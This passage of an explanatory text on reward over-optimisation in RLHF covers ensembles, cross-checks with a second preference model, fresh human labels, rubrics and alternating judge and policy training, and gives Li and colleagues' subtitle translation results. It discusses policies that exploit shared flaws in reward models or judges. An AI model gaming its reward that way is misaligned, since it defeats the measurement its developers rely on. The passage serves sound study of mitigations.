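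*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists ensembles among the remedies for over-optimisation but gives no measurements. The closest evidence from human judgements comes from selecting translations, where Kovacs and colleagues found that combining varied metrics reduced errors but combining two versions of the same metric did not. This may not carry over to training, because a policy has many more chances to find a fault that all the models share.

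A second preference model can also help detect when a policy has been over-optimised against the first. The textbook describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half. They optimised a policy against one model and used the other, rather than people, to judge its outputs. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This test needs no new labels, but it cannot detect a fault that both models have learned.

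#### Fresh human labels

Stiennon and colleagues worked in rounds, retraining their preference model on people's comparisons of newer summaries before optimising the policy again. This targets the cause of over-optimisation most directly. People judged the final policies, but the later rounds also brought more comparisons and other improvements, so these judgements do not isolate the effect of using newer summaries.

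Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that effect. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same throughout, the gold score rises by

βd log k.

In the earlier example, with β = 0.15 and d = 7.4, four rounds would add 1.54 to a gold score of 1.11. This is an untested prediction from a synthetic experiment. The benefit can't grow without limit, since the formula must break down when the rounds become very short. Fresh labels also don't correct the labellers' own errors.

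#### Written criteria

A high reward is harder to earn through one superficial feature under a rubric than under a single overall score, because an answer has to satisfy several separate criteria. Gehrmann recommends rubrics and other varied rewards for this reason, but he does not report an experiment that compares a policy trained on a rubric with one trained on an overall score.

The Hunyuan Team's detailed rubric hardly changed how well a judge agreed with people about translations. A detailed rubric might still help in training, where it matters more that the judge isn't fooled by unusual answers than that it agrees with people on average. But the judge has to apply each criterion correctly, and a judge that accepts "Solution" as a correct answer might also accept it as meeting a criterion.

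#### Training the judge and the policy in turn

Li and colleagues tried to solve their subtitle problem without new human labels. In each round, they trained the reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to the policy's latest ones, and then trained the policy on the updated reward. To keep the reward model penalizing old faults, they mixed in some translations from earlier rounds.

GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and style. These are the averages, together with the scores from CometKiwi:

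| Model | GPT-4o rating | CometKiwi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Ordinary training on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| After round 1 | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| After round 2 | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| After round 3 | 3.53 | 66.49 |

Updating the reward model once moved the result from worse than ordinary training to better than it. In the third round, ratings from GPT-4o fell, reversing part of the gain, while CometKiwi scores kept rising. Li and colleagues suspect that "better than the policy, more like GPT-4o" is too loose a target when a sentence has so many possible translations.

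They therefore gave the reward model a second output, which predicts a translation's BLEU score without the reference. On ordinary English–Chinese text, three rounds without this addition lowered BLEU from 31.50 to 30.14, while three rounds with it raised BLEU to 39.39. The final CometKiwi score was also slightly higher with the addition (72.60 versus 71.91). The rise in BLEU is weak evidence of quality because the reward directly targeted BLEU.

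The subtitle ratings have a similar weakness. GPT-4o wrote the translations that the policy learned to imitate, then graded subtitles using its own translations as references. Three people not involved in the study also rated subtitle translations, and their average scores were close to GPT-4o's. That supports using GPT-4o to judge these texts, but the comparison between rounds uses GPT-4o's ratings, not theirs.
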